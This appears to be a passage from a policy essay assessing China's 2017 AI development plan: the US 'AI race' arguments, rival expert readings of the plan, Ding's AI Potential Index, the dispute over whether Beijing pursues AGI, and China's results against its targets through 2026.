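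Critics of the warnings question the motives of the people who made them. Transformer reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". The 2017 plan would not have supported Altman's claim, since it mentions AGI only as a research topic. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company, Scale AI, sells to the military and had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

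Opponents of AI regulation also used the argument. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before release. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and linked every proposal to China, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

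Transformer acknowledges that some of the people making these arguments sincerely believed them, and discloses that its main funder also supported two of the research organizations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Its claim that American fears of losing an AI race began with the release of the 2017 plan is less convincing, given what The Atlantic and the Wilson Center had already published that year.

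Schmidt stood to gain financially from easier immigration, but that did not make his warning false, and easier immigration was also a sensible way to attract researchers. The bigger weakness of the race argument is that it could justify almost any policy, so people could agree on what the 2017 plan said and still disagree about what Washington should do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the danger of China building powerful AI first as a reason to tighten chip controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, maintained that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

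## Whether China was racing: rival readings and the record to 2026

Analysts disagreed about whether China was racing as soon as they had the 2017 plan in English. Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre called the plan "not a moonshot" in the analysis he and his colleagues published with the translation. The American Moon programme had one clear aim, to land a person there and bring them home, whereas the State Council's plan had hundreds. Creemers compared them to a list for Santa Claus, with little about how to achieve them except by spending money.

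Creemers saw the plan as a product of Chinese central planning, in which the party names the main tension of a period and then works through the smaller problems that follow from it. In 2017 the main tension was between the country's material needs and its lagging productivity. Creemers saw AI as one more way to tackle problems such as city traffic and the conduct of civil servants, and thought some of the plan's phrases were there only to keep rival ministries content. Creemers expected officials to put considerable resources into the plan, but thought it a mistake to see it merely as a "ploy for world domination".

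Elsa Kania, writing in the same analysis, put more weight on rivalry. Kania wrote that Chinese leaders saw technological innovation as a core part of international competition, and that the plan was too detailed to be only rhetoric. Kania's own forecast was that China might come to lead the world in AI, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". Kania also expected the army to pursue what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, which could change the nature of military power.

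The two readings are compatible because a government can want AI for both hospitals and command posts. The plan doesn't rank its aims, and Creemers and Kania disagreed about which mattered most.

### A wish list for mayors

*How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), by Matt Sheehan of MacroPolo, contrasted the plan with China's high-speed railways, which central officials designed and state-owned companies largely built over a decade for about $360 billion. Sheehan argued that AI has too many uses for that kind of planning and that most of the energy was in private companies, so the State Council had written a wish list and left others to supply the items.

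In English, the plan's strategic goals take up 530 words and its list of tasks 6,704. Most foreign readers concentrated on the goals, but a mayor can do more with a specific task, such as smart parcel sorting, than with an instruction to lead the world. Because the party decides who gets promoted, ambitious officials would search the list for anything feasible in their area and support it with subsidies, public contracts or trial projects. Companies would gain customers and data, and more start-ups would follow. Sheehan's examples included a branch of the Beijing police that spent 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) on software for tracking people and a Nanjing development zone with an 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) AI fund.

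Sheehan expected officials to waste perhaps tens of billions of dollars, and thought the method would suit the plan's economic goals better than its scientific ones. Subsidies can speed up the spread of a technology that already works, but they are much less likely to produce something like deep learning, which a handful of researchers developed in a neglected area of the field. Chips and military projects were exceptions to the wish-list reading, because Beijing directed those more closely.

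### Ding's score of 17 to 33

Ding set out to correct four myths: that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan, that the state ran everything from the top, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that Chinese experts hardly discussed ethics and safety. Ding cited a book from Tencent's research institute that called for "strong regulations" as evidence against the last myth. But Ding also noted that only one of the more than 150 people at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, worked at a Chinese institution.

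To test the claim that China was winning, Ding built the AI Potential Index, which estimates a country's share of the world's AI capabilities. A score of 100 would mean a country controlled all of them. Ding chose four drivers of AI development and used one or more measures for each, expressed as percentages of the world total. Ding then averaged the measures to score each driver and averaged the four scores to get the index.

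| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | Number of AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Companies | Number of AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
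| **Index** | **Average of the four drivers** | **17** | **33** |

Ding called the index a first cut, and its measures are rough. The figure of 417 million American phone users exceeds the country's population, so it must count subscriptions. The number of phones is also a poor measure of data quality. The hardware score covers all semiconductors. Without that score, the same arithmetic gives China 21 and the United States 28, so the finding that China had half of America's capabilities depends heavily on chips.

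Some Chinese executives thought data mattered more than anything else. Ding calculated that data would need more than four times the weight of each of the other drivers for China to catch up. The multiple is slightly above five when calculated from the index's own figures.

The numbers also went out of date quickly. China's share of the world's funding for AI start-ups rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, and Ding averaged that 48% with investment figures going back to 2012. Most importantly, the index measured resources and activity, not what either country's AI systems could do. It was good evidence against the claim that China was already winning in 2018, but it was not a forecast of later progress.

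### Was AGI the goal?

By 2025 the argument had moved from whether China wanted to lead in AI to whether it wanted to be first to build AGI. The AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper itself makes a slightly more cautious claim, that China is not obviously racing "at any rate in public".

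Yi-Ling Liu, one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, set out the evidence in Transformer. Much of it comes from AI Plus, the State Council's August 2025 policy to spread AI through the economy and public services. Its targets are more than 70% adoption of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it doesn't mention AGI. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* compared AI Plus with the Trump administration's Action Plan, published the month before. The phrase "national security" appears 24 times in the American document and once in the Chinese one, where it concerns domestic governance, and AI Plus doesn't mention the military.

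Despite that omission, China's five-year plan for 2026–2030, adopted in March 2026, gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, according to the defence publisher Janes. Kania's military reading is therefore better supported than AI Plus alone would suggest.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, makes the opposite case to Liu's. Johnson argues that frontier research and the spread of applications are two halves of one strategy, and that AGI has become an explicit policy goal. The two sides rely on these passages:

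| Text | What it contains on AGI |
|---|---|
| 2017 plan | The Chinese term for AGI, in a list of research topics |
| Xi Jinping to the Politburo, 2018 | A call to explore AI's "uncharted zones", without the term |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | "Exploring new paths toward AGI", with support for computing, data and testing |
| AI Plus, 2025 | AI agents and scientific models, without the term |
| Five-year plan, 2026 | A promise to explore development paths for AGI |

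Johnson's best evidence is that local public institutions are explicitly pursuing AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry, has the task of building agents with core human cognitive abilities. Shanghai followed with its own AGI programme in April 2025.

The case is weaker for the central government. Johnson writes that with AI Plus the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", but the passages Johnson quotes in support are about agents, devices and large models. A country could reach 90% adoption with AI that falls well short of AGI. Johnson also quotes the Chinese term for AGI from the 2017 plan, but then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use it.

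The five-year plan came out after Johnson's study and helps its argument somewhat. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's reference to AGI the first explicit one in a major national policy document, but the 2017 plan also had one. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) mentions a reference at a 2023 Politburo session, which Johnson could have used but didn't.

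The translation is disputed. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which Liu considers less loaded than "AGI", though Xinhua, the state news agency, used "artificial general intelligence" in its English report, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The verb "explore" matters more than the choice of noun. Trivium China took it as a sign that Beijing was not convinced that current methods were the only route to more general AI, and Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

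In a forum discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one commenter pointed out that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Another replied that five-year plans affect the promotion of provincial leaders, so the line would commit state resources. If Sheehan is right about how officials read such documents, half a sentence could lead to many provincial projects, but that would still be far from a national programme to build AGI first.

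Spending is harder to disguise than wording. Liu found no concerted government move to centralize computing power, which a state drive for AGI would need. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that says it is pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. However, American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so their spending may be low partly because they can't get all they want. Sheehan acknowledges in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that a secret programme is also possible, but argues that a government short of money, chips and talent probably reveals its priorities by where it sends them, and that AI Plus sends them to applications.

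Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is convincing if it concerns a state race to superintelligence, but it would go too far if applied to AI in general. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was a way to win the initiative in global technological competition.

### The targets and the results

The State Council wanted China's AI to match advanced levels worldwide by 2020, but China probably fell short overall. Schmidt's commission judged in 2021 that the United States was still ahead on most indexes. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that Chinese science policymakers at about that time felt they were "still doing the catching up". The target was vague enough for officials to claim success anyway, because a country can reach an advanced level in a field without matching the leading country.

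The record on the 2025 goals is mixed:

- **World-leading in some technologies and applications.** China has a good claim here. It ranked first in downloads of open-source AI models, according to the industry minister, Li Lecheng, in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Downloads measure popularity, though, and these models are free.
- **Major breakthroughs in basic theory.** The evidence is weaker. In a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025) put China first in the number of AI papers and credited it with over 70% of AI patent filings, but the United States still dominated the most-cited papers.
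- **AI as the main force behind industrial upgrading.** This looks premature. Li reported that just over 30% of manufacturers with an annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025.

By comparison, China appears to have done well on its yuan targets. Li put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($174 billion) in 2025, three times the target for that year and above the 1 trillion yuan set for 2030. A research institute under Li's ministry had given the same figure three months earlier, in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025), so the two reports are not independent.

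The figure is also hard to compare with the plan, which never defined the core industry. It is 80 times iiMedia's estimate of 15 billion yuan for 2017, which implies growth of 73% a year for eight years. The number of AI companies grew by much less, from about 585 in Ding's data to 6,200. Some of the growth is surely real, but officials may also be counting products that iiMedia left out. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* suggests that the drafters might call their targets "educated guesses", and exceeding a guess by this much is weak evidence that the policy succeeded.

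In March 2026 the head of China's economic planning agency cited a projection that AI-related output would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure the State Council had chosen in 2017.

### The gap in 2026

In March 2026, seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis came from Chinese developers, according to Caixin. That count does not measure how close China's best model was to the leading one.

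Caixin also ranks Chinese technology companies second only to American ones, and attributes their growing share of the world market to low costs and open-source models. Customers may therefore be choosing Chinese models for their price rather than their performance. Summarizing the plan in 2017, Schmidt said China would be "better than us" by 2025, but that did not happen.

### The plan or the companies?

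Chinese companies were already investing heavily in AI when the plan came out. In the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, Triolo and Webster expected this momentum to put China among the leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, though perhaps not because of the plan. The science ministry's choice of a "national team" of four AI companies fits their view, since MacroPolo described the choice as mostly recognizing firms that were already ahead.

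Sheehan, who talked to entrepreneurs, investors and students in China at the time, gives the plan more credit. Sheehan believes it had a "real material impact", with a surge of start-ups and a much larger research base in the years that followed, but grants that nobody can fully separate a policy's effect from growth already under way. For example, start-up funding jumped in 2017, but the State Council released the plan only in July, halfway through the year.

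The later record makes it less likely that China's success in AI was simply the state's doing. Sheehan, using figures from the data firm ITJuzi, reports that private investment in Chinese AI companies peaked at about $25 billion in 2021 and fell to $8.6 billion in 2024. Sheehan blames this partly on the government, whose campaign against big technology companies from 2020 left investors wary. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba released China's best-known models during or after that slump. The plan may still have helped those companies indirectly, since they needed graduates and it called for more AI degrees and doctoral places.

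Chips are the best test of what Beijing can do when it directs an effort more closely. In 2018 Ding reported that Chinese factories met less than 13% of the country's demand for integrated circuits. By 2025, despite export controls designed to prevent such progress, Huawei had a chip, the Ascend 910C, that UTS considered comparable to top American products. But the five-year plan of 2026 calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve technological self-reliance, nearly nine years after the State Council first listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses in AI.
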